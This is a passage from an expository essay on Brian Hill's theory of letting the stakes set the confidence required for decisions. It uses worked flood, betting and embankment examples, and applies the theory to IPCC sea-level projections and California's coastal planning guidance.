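Analysts could build the sets by taking one best-estimate distribution and including every distribution within a certain distance of it, with a larger distance for higher confidence. Statisticians and macroeconomists already use sets of this shape with ordinary maxmin, so they have methods for finding the best option. Hill points out that his approach would also give them a reason, which they currently lack, for choosing one distance over another.

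### When confidence is too low to choose

Maxmin always gives an answer, even when the evidence hardly supports one. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, develops a version in which the decision maker may have no preference at all. The stakes now belong to the choice between two options, f and g, and she prefers f only if every distribution in the relevant set favours it:

$$f \succsim g \iff EU_p(f) \ge EU_p(g) \ \text{ for every } p \in D(f,g)$$

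If f is better under some distributions and g is better under others, she is undecided. She can then put off the decision or stay with what she has.

For example, an urn contains black and white balls in unknown numbers, and 9 of 15 draws were black. A small bet pays $15 on black and loses $10 on white, so it is worth taking if more than 40 percent of the balls are black. If exactly 40 percent were black, the chance of drawing 9 or more black balls in 15 draws would be about 9.5 percent. A statistician who tests at the 10 percent level would therefore reject 40 percent in favour of a higher figure, but one who tests at the 5 percent level would not. When the possible loss is $10, the 10 percent level seems good enough, so the decision maker takes the bet. If the bet instead pays $1.5 million and loses $1 million, she may well want the 5 percent level. The draws don't meet that standard, so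 she has no preference between taking the bet and declining it.

Here, a person who prefers taking the small bet may be undecided about the large one but, unlike the governor, can't prefer refusing it. Every distribution in the smaller set favours the bet and also belongs to the larger set, so the distributions in the larger set can't all be against it. Hill regards this as a mild departure from the standard theory, because whenever the person does have a preference, it goes in the direction that the usual independence axiom would require.

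In the flood example, this version gives a different result from maxmin. With high confidence, the expected loss without the barrier is between 0 and 3.3 million, and the barrier costs 2 million. Building is better under some distributions in the set and worse under others, so the town is undecided. Waiting may be sensible if the town uses the time to commission a survey. But if being undecided means carrying on as before, the town has no barrier, although it would have built one under maxmin with the same set and the same stakes. Demanding more confidence can therefore reduce protection when the danger already exists and doing nothing is the default.

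Hill also suggests this approach could explain why people resist large reforms that most economists consider beneficial, particularly after a crisis, when they have little confidence in their beliefs. They might accept smaller reforms in the same direction, because less is at stake in each.

Hill distinguishes two ways of choosing when a decision maker can't wait. She can respect confidence, which means still using only the beliefs she holds firmly enough for the stakes, but applying a more decisive rule to them, such as maxmin. Or she can go on hunches, which means switching to her smallest set and so using everything she believes, however weakly. Hill's examples are a doctor choosing a treatment, who might respect confidence, and an entrepreneur following a gut feeling, who might go on hunches.

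Suppose her best estimate for the urn is 60 percent black, and the set of probabilities that matches the large bet runs from 35 to 80 percent. If she uses only her best estimate, the bet has an expected gain of $500,000 and she takes it. If she takes her confidence into account and uses maxmin, she evaluates the bet at 35 percent, where it has an expected loss of $125,000, and she refuses it.

When the smallest set contains a single distribution, going on hunches is the same as maximising ordinary expected utility. The theory can therefore include Broome's advice to stick with expected value as one way to choose when waiting is no longer possible. It also distinguishes whether a policymaker can name a precise probability from whether she should act on it, two questions that are easily confused.

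Respecting confidence has a complication of its own if the stakes still belong to pairs of options. Here is an example from Hill, with an event whose probability is 60 percent on the best estimate:

- A pays 500 for certain.
- B pays 4,100 if the event happens and loses 2,000 if it doesn't.
- C pays 1,000 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

B could lose 2,000, so whenever the decision maker compares B with another option, she widens the range for the event to 40 to 80 percent. The lowest expected value is then 440 for B and 400 for C, so she prefers A to B (500 against 440) and B to C (440 against 400). Neither A nor C can lose anything, so she compares them using the best estimate, which gives C a value of 600, and prefers C to A. She now prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could keep switching between them indefinitely.

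The circle arises because C is worth 400 in one comparison and 600 in another. If each option has its own stakes, as in the 2013 rule, C is always worth 600, A 500 and B 440, so the circle disappears. Hill proves that any way of completing her preferences that respects confidence and avoids such circles must in effect give each option its own stakes.

### Who supplies the ranking and who sets the caution

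In Bayesian decision theory, experts can supply the probabilities while policymakers supply the utilities. Hill wants to keep this division of labour, and he explains how using two characters, Ann and Bob.

Ann and Bob are each considering a bet that pays $1 billion if the next ball from an urn is black. All they know is that the urn contains only black and white balls. They have the same nested sets, but for a bet of this size Ann uses the set in which the probability of black runs from 0 to 1, and Bob uses the one from 0.25 to 0.75. If utility is money, the bet is worth nothing to Ann and $250 million to Bob. If someone offered it to them for $100 million, Bob would buy it and Ann wouldn't.

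Ann and Bob agree about the urn. Both believe that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, but only Bob is willing to rely on a belief held with so little confidence when $1 billion is at stake. This is a difference in taste, like a difference in how much risk two investors will bear, and they wouldn't need more information about the urn's contents to resolve it. They would differ in belief if the range from 0.25 to 0.75 were not among Ann's sets.

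With ordinary maxmin, an observer who sees Ann using probabilities from 0 to 1 and Bob using 0.25 to 0.75 can't tell whether Bob has reasons to exclude the extreme probabilities or is just bolder. Hill supports his interpretation with a theorem about people who have the same utilities and the same nested sets. One such person is more averse to ambiguity than another exactly when her cautiousness coefficient gives her a set at least as large as the other's at every level of stakes.

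The scientists' job is therefore to supply the nested sets, and the policymakers' is to supply the utilities and the cautiousness coefficient. Hill does not expect this division to be perfectly clean in practice, as it isn't with ordinary probabilities either, but he claims that a theory for public decisions should at least make the division possible.

The smooth ambiguity rule is also meant to separate belief, represented by the weights, from attitude, represented by the curve. Hill doubts that it can do this and still account for confidence. Suppose one group of scientists is very confident in a distribution, while another has no confidence in any distribution but names the same one when pressed. If both are describing gaps in their knowledge rather than chance in the world, they give the policymaker the same input, so under the rule she has to make the same decision in both cases. A defender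 could reply that the second group should have spread its weights more widely. That may be right, but the group would then have to give exact weights after saying it doesn't have them.

Choosing a single confidence level to report is partly a value judgement about how cautious to be, which is the policymakers' job. If the town's scientists publish only their high-confidence range, the town has to use it for the sports pavilion too. The worst expected loss for the pavilion is then 33,000, and the town spends 20,000 on a small barrier that it would not have wanted at its own level of caution. If they publish only the medium-confidence range, the worst expected loss in the main decision falls to 1.5 million, and a town that relies on this figure does not build the large barrier.

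Either way, the scientists have set the level of caution for someone else's decision, perhaps without meaning to. Choosing the middle of the scale wouldn't avoid this, because any single level will be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

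## Objections to letting the stakes set the required confidence

Many Bayesians will object that the size of a loss should never affect its probability. The town uses 15 percent as the highest probability of a flood when it threatens only the sports pavilion, but 33 percent when the same flood threatens the whole town.

### Whether utilities already count the stakes

A flood would do 100 times as much damage to the town as to the pavilion, and the utilities already reflect that. But the town's worst expected loss is 220 times the pavilion's (3.3 million against 15,000), because the bigger loss is also multiplied by a higher probability. Someone who follows Broome's advice to stick with expected value theory can call this double counting. They would say a loss 100 times as bad should count 100 times as much, and a town that wants it to count more has chosen the wrong utilities.

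Hill replies, as in the governor's case, that the beliefs stay the same and only the required confidence changes. He also proves that if someone's choices fit his rule, those choices determine both her nested sets and her cautiousness coefficient, once a scale for her utility is set. An observer who knew enough of her choices could therefore tell, in principle, whether she had changed her mind about floods or had only become more cautious.

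This answers the charge that the stakes distort beliefs, but not the charge of double counting. The reply to that second charge is that under Hill's rule, the stakes have an extra effect only when the evidence is weak, and utilities contain no information about evidence. If the same town had excellent flood records, so that every nested set gave exactly 15 percent, its expected losses would be 1.5 million and 15,000, and the ratio would be 100 after all. Hill gives the example of a doctor with two patients. On the doctor's best estimate, each has a two-thirds probability of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The first patient's tests all support that figure, while the second patient's tests contradict each other. If the outcomes matter equally for both patients and the doctor may still reasonably be more cautious with the second, the utilities can't be the reason.

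A Bayesian can also explain why people want better evidence for bigger decisions by pointing out that information is worth more when more is at stake. The flood survey that was worth up to 460,000 for the main barrier is worth only up to 4,600 for the pavilion, where every amount is a hundredth as large. If the survey costs 50,000, a town that maximizes expected utility with a single probability will commission it for the main barrier but not for the pavilion. This probably accounts for much of the appeal of Hill's maxim, and perhaps for the doctor's caution too, since she could order more tests. It doesn't cover decisions that can't wait. For those, the charge of double counting fails, but Hill's rule will still appeal only to people who think weak evidence is a reason for caution, as in the choice between the tested and the untested coin.

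### One large bet or a thousand small ones

Hill's governor refuses bet f, which could lose him $1 billion, but accepts bet g, which is the same bet at a thousandth of the size. Someone could therefore get him to take the equivalent of f by offering him g a thousand times on the same draw. If he considers each offer by itself, he sees a possible loss of only $1 million, so he trusts his advisers, values each copy at $9,989.90 and accepts it.

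The same thing can happen to a town council that owns a hundred pavilions, all of which would be damaged by one flood. If officials decide about one building at a time, they find medium confidence sufficient and protect none of them. If they decide about all hundred together, the possible loss is 10 million and the barriers cost 2 million, as in the main decision, so they require high confidence and protect every building. A rule is hard to defend if its answer depends on how the council divides up its work.

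Hill's proof that nobody can make a Dutch book against such a person covers bets that she prices one at a time. It does apply to the thousand copies of g, which earn the governor $10 million if the ball is blue. But if he accepts them one at a time and then looks at the total, he values it at −$100,000 and would pay $99,000 to get rid of it. He would then have lost $99,000 whatever the colour of the ball.

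To prevent this, the governor can assess his whole position every time, including the bets he already holds. In one variant of the example, Hill has him disregard his advisers whenever he could lose more than $10 million. With that limit, the value of his position depends on how many copies he holds:

| Copies of g | Most he could lose | Highest probability of red he uses | Value of the position |
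|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 0.00001 | $9,989.90 |
| 10 | $10 million | 0.00001 | $99,899 |
| 11 | $11 million | 0.01 | −$1,100 |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 0.01 | −$100,000 |

He accepts ten copies and refuses the eleventh. A Bayesian with the same utilities would want either all thousand copies or none, but capping exposure to one hazard is not unusual. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, similarly applies the required confidence to everything an insurer has sold and prices a new contract by what it adds to the total.

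Hill's conditions on betting also allow the governor to stop at ten. One of them, Packaging, requires someone who would buy each of two bets at certain stakes to buy the combination too, but only when it is scaled back down to those stakes.

The town can answer the splitting objection by measuring stakes for a whole policy instead of a single decision. It then has to settle which decisions count as one policy. The hundred pavilions belong together because one flood would damage them all. But the town also faces fires and lawsuits, and if it adds up everything that could go wrong, every decision has high stakes.

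### Three measures of the stakes

The town could measure an option's stakes by its worst outcome, by the gap between its best and worst outcomes, or by how much it could lose compared with the status quo. Suppose the town owes the national government a levy of 2 million, which it has to pay whatever it does about floods. The three measures then lead to three different sets of decisions:

| Measure of stakes | Main barrier | Pavilion's barrier |
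|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Build | Build |
| Gap between best and worst outcomes | Build | Don't build |
| Loss against the status quo | Don't build | Don't build |

With the levy, a town that leaves the pavilion unprotected could pay 2.1 million. If the stakes are measured by the worst outcome, the decision now requires high confidence, even though the levy has nothing to do with floods. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is still 100,000, so medium confidence is enough if the stakes are measured by that gap.

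If the town measures losses against the status quo, carrying on without a barrier counts as no loss. The town therefore uses the medium-confidence limit even for the main barrier, finds a worst expected loss of 1.5 million and doesn't build. Measuring losses this way favours inaction whenever the danger already exists.

The gap between outcomes has a different defect, which is that good news can count against an option. Say the town could lose 900,000 by leaving a warehouse unprotected. The gap is below the town's limit of 1 million for medium confidence, so the worst expected loss is 15 percent of 900,000, or 135,000. Now a tenant offers 200,000 in rent, payable only if there is no flood. The gap grows to 1.1 million, the town switches to the high-confidence limit, and the value of the option in millions becomes:

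$$0.67 \times 0.2 - 0.33 \times 0.9 = -0.163$$

The option is at least as good as before whatever happens, but its value has fallen from −135,000 to −163,000. This can't happen under the worst-outcome measure, because improving an outcome never raises the stakes. The problem with the levy is also easy to fix by leaving out costs that are the same under every option. With that correction, the worst-outcome measure seems the easiest of the three to defend.

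Someone still has to judge how bad the worst outcome is. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, a paper on using Hill's approach with several scientific models at once, scores stakes from 0 to 1. In its example, a bettor who could lose £50 compares the bet with other decisions in her life and scores its stakes at 0.5, though a richer person might score the same bet at 0.1.

Bradley and colleagues point out that these judgements are much harder to settle for climate policy, because they should reflect the interests of people living in different places and at different times.

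### A remote catastrophe under every option

An earthquake could destroy the town at a cost of 1 billion, whatever the town does about its pavilion. If the list of possible outcomes includes the earthquake, protecting the pavilion and leaving it alone have practically the same worst outcome, so both require the widest set of probabilities. The earthquake adds the same expected loss to both options, but including it raises the upper limit on the probability of a flood to at least 33 percent, which is enough to make the town protect the pavilion. The same happens with every other small decision, so Hill's rule turns into ordinary maxmin with the widest set.

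Hill's model excludes outcomes only in circumstances that don't affect a person's preferences, such as those she considers impossible, and a remote earthquake is not one of these. The town could still leave the earthquake off the list, as people do in most everyday decisions, but the stakes would then depend on what an analyst happened to include.

Hill also suggests measuring stakes by the probability of a result below some threshold, such as a loss of more than 1 million. An earthquake with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would then hardly raise the stakes. However, the town has to take that probability from one of its nested sets. If it uses the smallest set, a poorly supported guess that a catastrophe is remote lowers the confidence the town requires, even for relying on that guess, but with the largest set, the catastrophe may no longer count as remote.

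A better solution is to count only losses that the decision could change. The earthquake does the same damage with or without a barrier around the pavilion, so that damage isn't counted, and the stakes are 100,000 again. This would suit Hill's later model, in which stakes are defined for a pair of options.

Letting the stakes set the required confidence doesn't help when the options could cause or prevent the catastrophe. In an epidemic, approving a barely tested vaccine and withholding it could each lead to many deaths. The stakes are high either way, so the decision maker has to rely on the widest set of probabilities, which may be too wide to give any guidance.

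### When the widest set excludes almost nothing

Hill answers the objection that his rule is too cautious by pointing out that, unlike ordinary maxmin, it can use a smaller set of probabilities when little is at stake. But when the stakes are highest, it is as cautious as maxmin with the widest set, which may exclude very little. Where scientists trust their models only to show what is possible, *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* recommends using a range even wider than the widest one the models produce, in the extreme case 0 to 100 percent.

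Bradley warns that with sets this wide, some rules will approve no action and others only very cautious ones. Maxmin can even pick the option that looks more dangerous. Suppose the town can keep an old embankment or replace it with a new type for 100,000, and a failure of either would cost 10 million. The best estimates of failure are 10 percent for the old one and 2 percent for the new one. At high confidence the ranges are 5 to 30 percent and 0 to 10 percent, and at very high confidence both are 0 to 100 percent. In millions:

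| Rule | Old embankment | New embankment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | −1.0 | −0.3 | New |
| Maxmin, high confidence | −3.0 | −1.1 | New |
| Maxmin, very high confidence | −10.0 | −10.1 | Old |
| Half lowest, half highest, very high confidence | −5.0 | −5.1 | Old |
| Half lowest, half best estimate, very high confidence | −5.5 | −5.2 | New |

At very high confidence, the worst case for both embankments is certain failure, so maxmin compares them only on price. Mixing the lowest and highest values doesn't help, because both ranges are equally wide. The last rule, which resembles one Ellsberg proposed in 1961, does choose the new embankment, but by giving weight to a best estimate. Hill's maxim forbids this, because the town has too little confidence in that estimate for a decision of this size.

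Deferring the decision is no better by itself. If the town requires every distribution in the widest set to favour an option, it has no preference and keeps the old embankment by default. Waiting makes sense if research could narrow the ranges before the embankment fails. If the town can't wait, it can respect its lack of confidence by using maxmin, which again selects the old embankment, or it can go on hunches and choose the new one. Going on hunches would mean making the largest decisions on the least evidence, even though the town's own rule demands the most evidence for them.

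The town could also be less cautious. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* treats the cautiousness coefficient as a way to soften maxmin, by requiring only moderate confidence across a wide range of stakes. With the high-confidence set, the town would choose the new embankment. This is probably the most practical solution, but it means the required confidence depends partly on how much confidence is available. A town that reserves "high confidence" for a fixed standard of evidence, as the same paper recommends, may find that nothing it knows about embankments meets the standard.

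### Plans, reversals and new evidence

Critics of rules that depart from expected utility have long argued that people who use them may make a plan and later refuse to carry it out. Hill answers this only briefly, but he can borrow replies that defenders of other non-Bayesian rules have developed, because one version of his approach keeps the independence axiom and the other always yields a preference. He also thinks that the Bayesians' trouble with severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage they have in consistency over time. This judgement about priorities won't persuade someone who thinks consistency over time matters more.

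His rule also lets the stakes alone reverse a decision. Suppose a coin toss decides which bet the governor faces. After heads, he must take the large bet f, and after tails, he may accept or refuse the small bet g. If he plans for both cases before the toss and measures the stakes for the whole plan, he could lose $1 billion, so he uses the 1 percent limit throughout. Bet g is then worth −$100, and he plans to refuse it. But if the coin lands tails, he can now lose at most $1 million, so g is worth $9,989.90 and he accepts it, even though he has learned nothing about the urn from the toss.

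He could avoid the reversal by considering each stage separately, but that same approach led him to accept a thousand small bets. Or he could stick to the original plan and turn down an attractive bet because of a danger that has passed. Measuring stakes for whole policies therefore solves the splitting problem but makes choices somewhat less consistent over time.

New evidence raises a separate question, which is how the nested sets themselves should change. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, assumes that learning alters only beliefs and leaves the stakes as they were. His maxim is to keep the conditional beliefs in which you have more confidence and give up those in which you have less. To apply it, take each set C in turn and remove the distributions that gave the evidence E too low a probability. Then update the remaining distributions in the ordinary Bayesian way:

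$$C' = \{\,p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in C,\ p(E) \ge \rho_E(C)\,\}$$

The threshold ρ is lower for larger sets, so excluding a distribution at high confidence takes stronger evidence. If every distribution in a set is excluded, the set disappears.

Hill's example is a coin that lands heads 75 times in 100 tosses. Beforehand, someone believed with low confidence that the coin was fair. She was more confident that its bias, whatever it was, would stay constant. At the highest level, she allowed that the bias might change after the hundredth toss. With Hill's thresholds, her probability of heads on the next toss changes as follows:

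| Confidence | Before the tosses | Threshold | After 75 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | Set disappears |
| Medium | 0–100% | 5% | About 70–80% |
| High | 0–100% | 1% | 0–100% |

A fair coin gives exactly 75 heads with a probability of about 1 in 5 million, so the smallest set doesn't survive. At medium confidence, the remaining values are those for which a constant bias x makes the result at least 5 percent probable:

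$$\binom{100}{75}x^{75}(1-x)^{25} \ge 0.05$$

This departs from what economists call dynamic consistency. Before the tosses, she would have planned never to spend 60 cents on a bet that pays $1 if the next toss is heads, even after seeing 75 heads, because at low stakes she valued it at 50 cents. After the tosses, she values it at about 70 cents and buys it. Most people would think she was right to change her mind.

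But a Bayesian can reach much the same belief without breaking a plan. If she starts 99 percent sure the coin is fair and spreads the other 1 percent evenly over all possible biases, seeing 75 heads raises her probability of heads to about 74 percent. The example therefore counts only against a Bayesian who was certain the coin was fair.

Hill's rule has a clearer advantage over other ways of updating sets. If someone knows only that a coin's bias is constant, updating every distribution and discarding none leaves the range of probabilities for the next toss at 0 to 100 percent, however many tosses she sees. Keeping only the distribution that best fits the data gives a single value of 75 percent. Hill's rule, with a threshold of 5 percent, gives about 70 to 80 percent. Hill's rule also makes deferring a decision more useful, since a set that excludes almost nothing today can become informative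 as data come in.

A fixed threshold, however, can eliminate a belief that fits the evidence well. The most likely result of tossing a fair coin 100 times is 50 heads, but its probability is only 8 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, even that result would eliminate the belief that the coin is fair. Hill avoids this problem by letting the threshold vary with the evidence, but someone must then choose a threshold for each new finding.

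### Confidence in a laboratory experiment

Hill offers his maxims mainly as advice, though he thinks they may also describe what people do. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) tested something close to his maxim about learning. They showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds, which was long enough to count them. A computer then picked a square at random, and participants estimated the probability that it was white. After seeing the result of a test of the square's colour, they gave a new estimate. The test was correct 60 percent of the time for some participants and 80 percent for others.

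To measure confidence, Chan and colleagues let participants choose between two ways of winning $3. They could bet on their estimate being within 3 percentage points of the right answer, or take a lottery with a known probability of winning. A participant who switches to the lottery only when its probability reaches 70 percent is treating her estimate as 70 percent likely to be that close.

In Bayesian theory, confidence of this kind shouldn't affect the new estimate. If someone counts 40 white squares and an 80 percent reliable test indicates white, the probability rises from 40 to 73 percent. Someone who only glimpsed the grid, but whose estimates average 40, should give the same answer. When participants had seen the grid for longer, they were more confident, gave more weight to their first estimate and moved less in response to the test. Chan and colleagues regard this as a mistake, but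 it fits Hill's idea that people hold on more firmly to beliefs they are more confident in. Everyone did the quick viewings first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

The experiment doesn't test whether people demand more confidence when more is at stake, because the prize was always $3. Testing that would require offering the same uncertain bet for small and large prizes. It would also require bets with known probabilities for both prizes, to separate a dislike of weak evidence from an ordinary dislike of large risks.

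## Sea-level rise and hurricane insurance as test cases

Coastal planners and insurers often have to decide when the available probability distributions disagree. The IPCC's latest sea-level projections give planners two nested ranges with different confidence levels, although confidence levels have a different meaning in Hill's theory. Three philosophers have used Hill's approach to work out an insurance price from a collection of hurricane models.

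### How the sixth report built its projections for 2100

Much of the disagreement about future sea level concerns the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. If the shelves broke up, the ice behind them could flow into the sea much faster. Some scientists also think tall ice cliffs at the exposed edge would collapse one after another, a process called marine ice cliff instability.

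The first three IPCC reports left rapid ice loss out of their projection tables because they treated a large loss before 2100 as improbable. By the fourth report, in 2007, scientists had seen changes in the ice that their models could not explain. That report concluded that the probability of faster loss couldn't be assessed and gave no likely range for sea level.

The authors of the sixth report found a way to give numbers without hiding the disagreement. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, describe the method, which several of them helped to develop. The team calculated four complete probability distributions for global sea-level rise, each with a different source for the ice sheets:

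- a comparison project that ran many ice-sheet models
- a second project with its own group of Antarctic models
- a single Antarctic model that includes ice cliff instability
- a study in which specialists estimated the ice loss themselves, following a formal procedure

The team then drew two probability boxes, a narrow one around the first two of these distributions and a wide one around all four. Each box's range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile among its distributions, so the range has a probability of at least 66 percent under every distribution in the box.

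The narrow box has medium confidence because two large groups of models agreed moderately well. The wide box has low confidence because there was little evidence or agreement about ice cliff instability. The range from the narrow box is labeled "likely", and the range from the wide box has no likelihood term.

Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise*, list the published ranges for 2100, measured from the average sea level of 1995–2014, and calculate the chance of more than a metre of rise across the wide box:

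| | Narrow box (medium confidence) | Wide box (low confidence) | Chance of more than 1 m, wide box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 0.3–0.6 m | No range in the report's main table | 0–7% |
| Very high emissions | 0.6–1.0 m | 0.6–1.6 m | 2–51% |

Under low emissions, none of the four distributions gives more than a 7 percent chance that sea level will rise by more than 1 metre. Kopp and colleagues conclude that the poorly understood ice processes add relatively little in this case. Under very high emissions, these processes matter a great deal, and the methods disagree more over time. By 2300, the model with ice cliff instability gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres.

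### Why the wider box has the lower confidence level

The two boxes are nested, like the sets in Hill's confidence ranking, but the larger box is labelled with lower confidence, whereas a larger set in Hill's ranking stands for more confidence. If sea-level rise has at least a 66 percent probability of falling between 0.6 and 1.0 metres, it has at least that probability of falling between 0.6 and 1.6 metres. It is therefore inconsistent to have medium confidence in the first claim and only low confidence in the second.

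The IPCC did not make this mistake, because its labels grade the evidence about the processes in each box, not confidence that the box contains the right distribution for the total rise. It wrote that the medium-confidence results consider "only processes for which projections can be made with at least medium confidence". The range of 0.6 to 1.0 metres is thus the likely effect of those processes, and it leaves open what others might add. Kopp and colleagues also treat the width of a box as a measure of ambiguity, and they associate more ambiguity with less confidence.

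A planner who treated the printed labels as Hill's confidence levels would apply the rule backwards. Low-stakes decisions require only low confidence, so she would use the wide box, which is labelled low confidence, for a car park and the narrow box for a hospital. To apply the rule correctly, she has to ignore the labels and use the wide box when more is at stake.

The confidence level that the wide box should then have is less clear. It covers more possibilities than the narrow one, but one of its two additional distributions comes from a single model and the other from a single group of experts. If "high confidence" means a fixed standard of evidence, the wide box may not meet it, even though it is the widest box the IPCC provides.

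In their reply to Harris, Bradley and colleagues appealed to the sixth report's practice, probably with these boxes in mind. But the IPCC did not grade the boxes the way Bradley and colleagues propose, so a decision maker still has to supply the grades.

### Planning advice that depends on risk tolerance

Coastal planners were already choosing which range of sea-level projections to use based on the decision they faced before the IPCC gave advice on this. In its 2019 special report on the oceans and ice, the IPCC for the first time advised readers on how to simplify its projections for planning. It explained that people who can easily adapt an investment later often use the likely range, while those deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher values and results from lower-confidence methods such as expert judgement. The IPCC's sixth assessment report contains similar advice.

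This is close to Hill's maxim, since the planner with more at stake uses the wider range. However, Hill separates how much a decision puts at risk from how cautious the decision maker is, and "risk tolerance" combines them. Two cities with identical hospitals could follow the advice and still choose different ranges, and the advice gives no way to tell whether the stakes or the caution explains the difference.

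In 2018, California told planners which sea-level projections to use for different levels of risk aversion. Kopp and colleagues recount that the state drew boxes around particular columns in a table of projections. For decisions with low risk aversion, planners were to use the 83rd percentile. For extreme risk aversion, they were to use a scenario called H++, which had no probability attached and put sea-level rise at San Francisco at 3.1 metres by 2100. *Responses to Reviewers*, published with a later critique of the guidance, quotes the test for using H++, which was whether flooding at that level "would have considerable public health, public safety, or environmental impacts".

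Not every step up such a table involves confidence. A planner who moves from the 83rd to the 95th percentile of one distribution is preparing for a rarer event, and someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution would do the same if the damage were large enough. Only the step to H++ resembles a change of set, because it takes the planner outside the distribution. Under New Jersey's guidance, all planners use the same probability box, which includes expert judgement, whatever is at stake. They change only the percentile, choosing a central value or one with less than a 17 or 5 percent chance of being exceeded.

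California has since replaced its guidance. The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) has five scenarios, which it names by the global rise they reach in 2100:

| Scenario | Rise by 2100 | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 m | Not for planning |
| Intermediate-Low | 0.5 m | Not for planning |
| Intermediate | 1.0 m | Sufficient alone for actions before 2050 |
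| Intermediate-High | 1.5 m | May be the highest case for medium to high risk aversion |
| High | 2.0 m | Worst case, mainly for extreme risk aversion |

California's sea-level guidance no longer includes the H++ scenario, because the state's scientific advisers consider it higher than the evidence now supports. Planners still choose a scenario according to their risk aversion, and the state advises them to examine several before settling on one. In answers to common questions, the California Ocean Protection Council (2024) explains that prescribing one scenario for everyone would stop communities from planning according to their own values. Hill gives a similar reason for leaving the cautiousness coefficient to policymakers.

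The new guidance is not entirely clear about how probable the High scenario is. According to its summary, the likelihood cannot be stated, but a later chapter gives an 8 percent chance of exceeding 2 metres. That figure assumes more than 4 °C of warming and includes the low-confidence ice processes. A planner who uses the 8 percent in a calculation without those two conditions would be treating it as much more certain than the scientists did.

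### One sea wall and two boxes

Suppose a city's sea wall will protect its sewage works unless the sea rises by more than 1 metre. If it rises further than that by 2100, the damage will cost 100 million. The city can raise the wall now for 30 million, or it can spend 5 million now on stronger foundations and another 30 million to raise the wall later if the sea is on course to pass 1 metre. The example leaves out interest and local differences in sea level, and assumes the city gets its warning in time.

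Under very high emissions, the range from the narrow box ends at 1.0 metre, which is the highest 83rd percentile. The probability of a larger rise is therefore at most about 17 percent. In the wide box it can be as high as 51 percent. These are the highest expected costs of each option, in millions:

| Option | Narrow box, very high emissions | Wide box, very high emissions | Wide box, low emissions |
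|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wall | 17 | 51 | 7 |
| Raise it now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Strengthen the foundations, raise later if needed | 10.1 | 20.3 | 7.1 |

If the city compares only the first two options under very high emissions, it leaves the wall as it is when it uses the narrow box and raises it when it uses the wide box. A city that follows Hill's rule and considers the loss of its sewage works high-stakes would use the wide box and raise the wall. It could still use the narrow box for a seafront car park where every amount is a hundredth as large, and leave the car park unprotected.

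The choice of emissions scenario matters as much as the choice of box. Under low emissions, even the wide box favours leaving the wall alone. The IPCC does not assign probabilities to its emissions scenarios, so the city needs a judgement from somewhere else. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and q were the probability of very high emissions, raising the wall would be worthwhile under the wide box when:

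$$51q + 7(1-q) > 30, \quad \text{so} \quad q > 0.52$$

Kopp and colleagues expect current policies to lead to emissions well below the very high scenario but significantly above the low one. The IPCC has no wide box for scenarios between the two, because too few studies exist to build one. Planners therefore lack the larger set for the futures they have most reason to consider.

The third option makes both problems less serious. It has the lowest worst-case cost with either box under very high emissions, and under low emissions it costs only 0.1 million more than doing nothing. Planners call this an adaptation pathway. They start with steps that are useful in any case and agree in advance which observations will trigger the next ones. California now recommends this approach for most coastal planning. It works only if the city has time to finish the wall after the warning arrives, and large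 projects around San Francisco Bay have often taken more than a decade to plan, approve and build.

### How regional planners misread "likely"

Before making any of these choices, a planner has to read the IPCC's range correctly, and many misread the one in the fifth report. The report used the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its model results, which would normally have a probability of 90 percent, but called it only "likely" because of doubts that the models captured all the uncertainty. Its authors later explained that they meant a probability of roughly one-third that sea level would fall outside the range.

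Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these figures without an IPCC author on the team to explain them. Four treated the likely range as having a probability of 90 percent. The fifth used the official definition of at least 66 percent. None used the intended probability of about 66 percent.

The error can change a decision. Under high emissions, the upper end of the fifth report's likely range was 0.98 metres. If a third of the probability lies outside the range and is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of exceeding 0.98 metres is about 17 percent. Reading it as a 90 percent range lowers that chance to 5 percent. For the city with the sewage works, the expected loss would fall from about 17 million to 5 million, so the city would reject a higher wall that cost 10 million. The IPCC had widened the uncertainty to allow for flaws in the models, and the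 misreading in the four assessments removed that allowance.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* suggests making this kind of adjustment openly by reporting at two confidence levels. The range could have been called "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence.

Planners also overlooked the fifth report's warning that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre to the likely range. Four of the five regional assessments made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as its reason. Because of this experience, the sixth report included the low-confidence projections in its main tables and figures. In the summary for policymakers, a dashed line shows the top of the wide box under very high emissions.

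### Whether to build on low-confidence projections

Other scientists worry that planners will take such projections too seriously. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025), in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*, propose that a scientific claim should justify construction or land purchases only if it has at least medium confidence. They would require several independent lines of good evidence and open review by a diverse group of experts. Planners could use low-confidence claims to test their long-term plans, but not to decide what to build now.

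Their main example is a 2016 paper by Robert DeConto and David Pollard, who used a model with ice cliff instability and found that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The paper received more news and social media attention than any other climate paper that year. In 2021, DeConto and colleagues lowered the figure to half a metre or less. A 2024 study used a more physical description of ice cliffs in three models and found that thinning and faster flow tend to stabilise the cliffs. Another group of experts concluded that even with 5 °C of warming, total sea-level rise by 2100 could not plausibly exceed about 1.55 metres.

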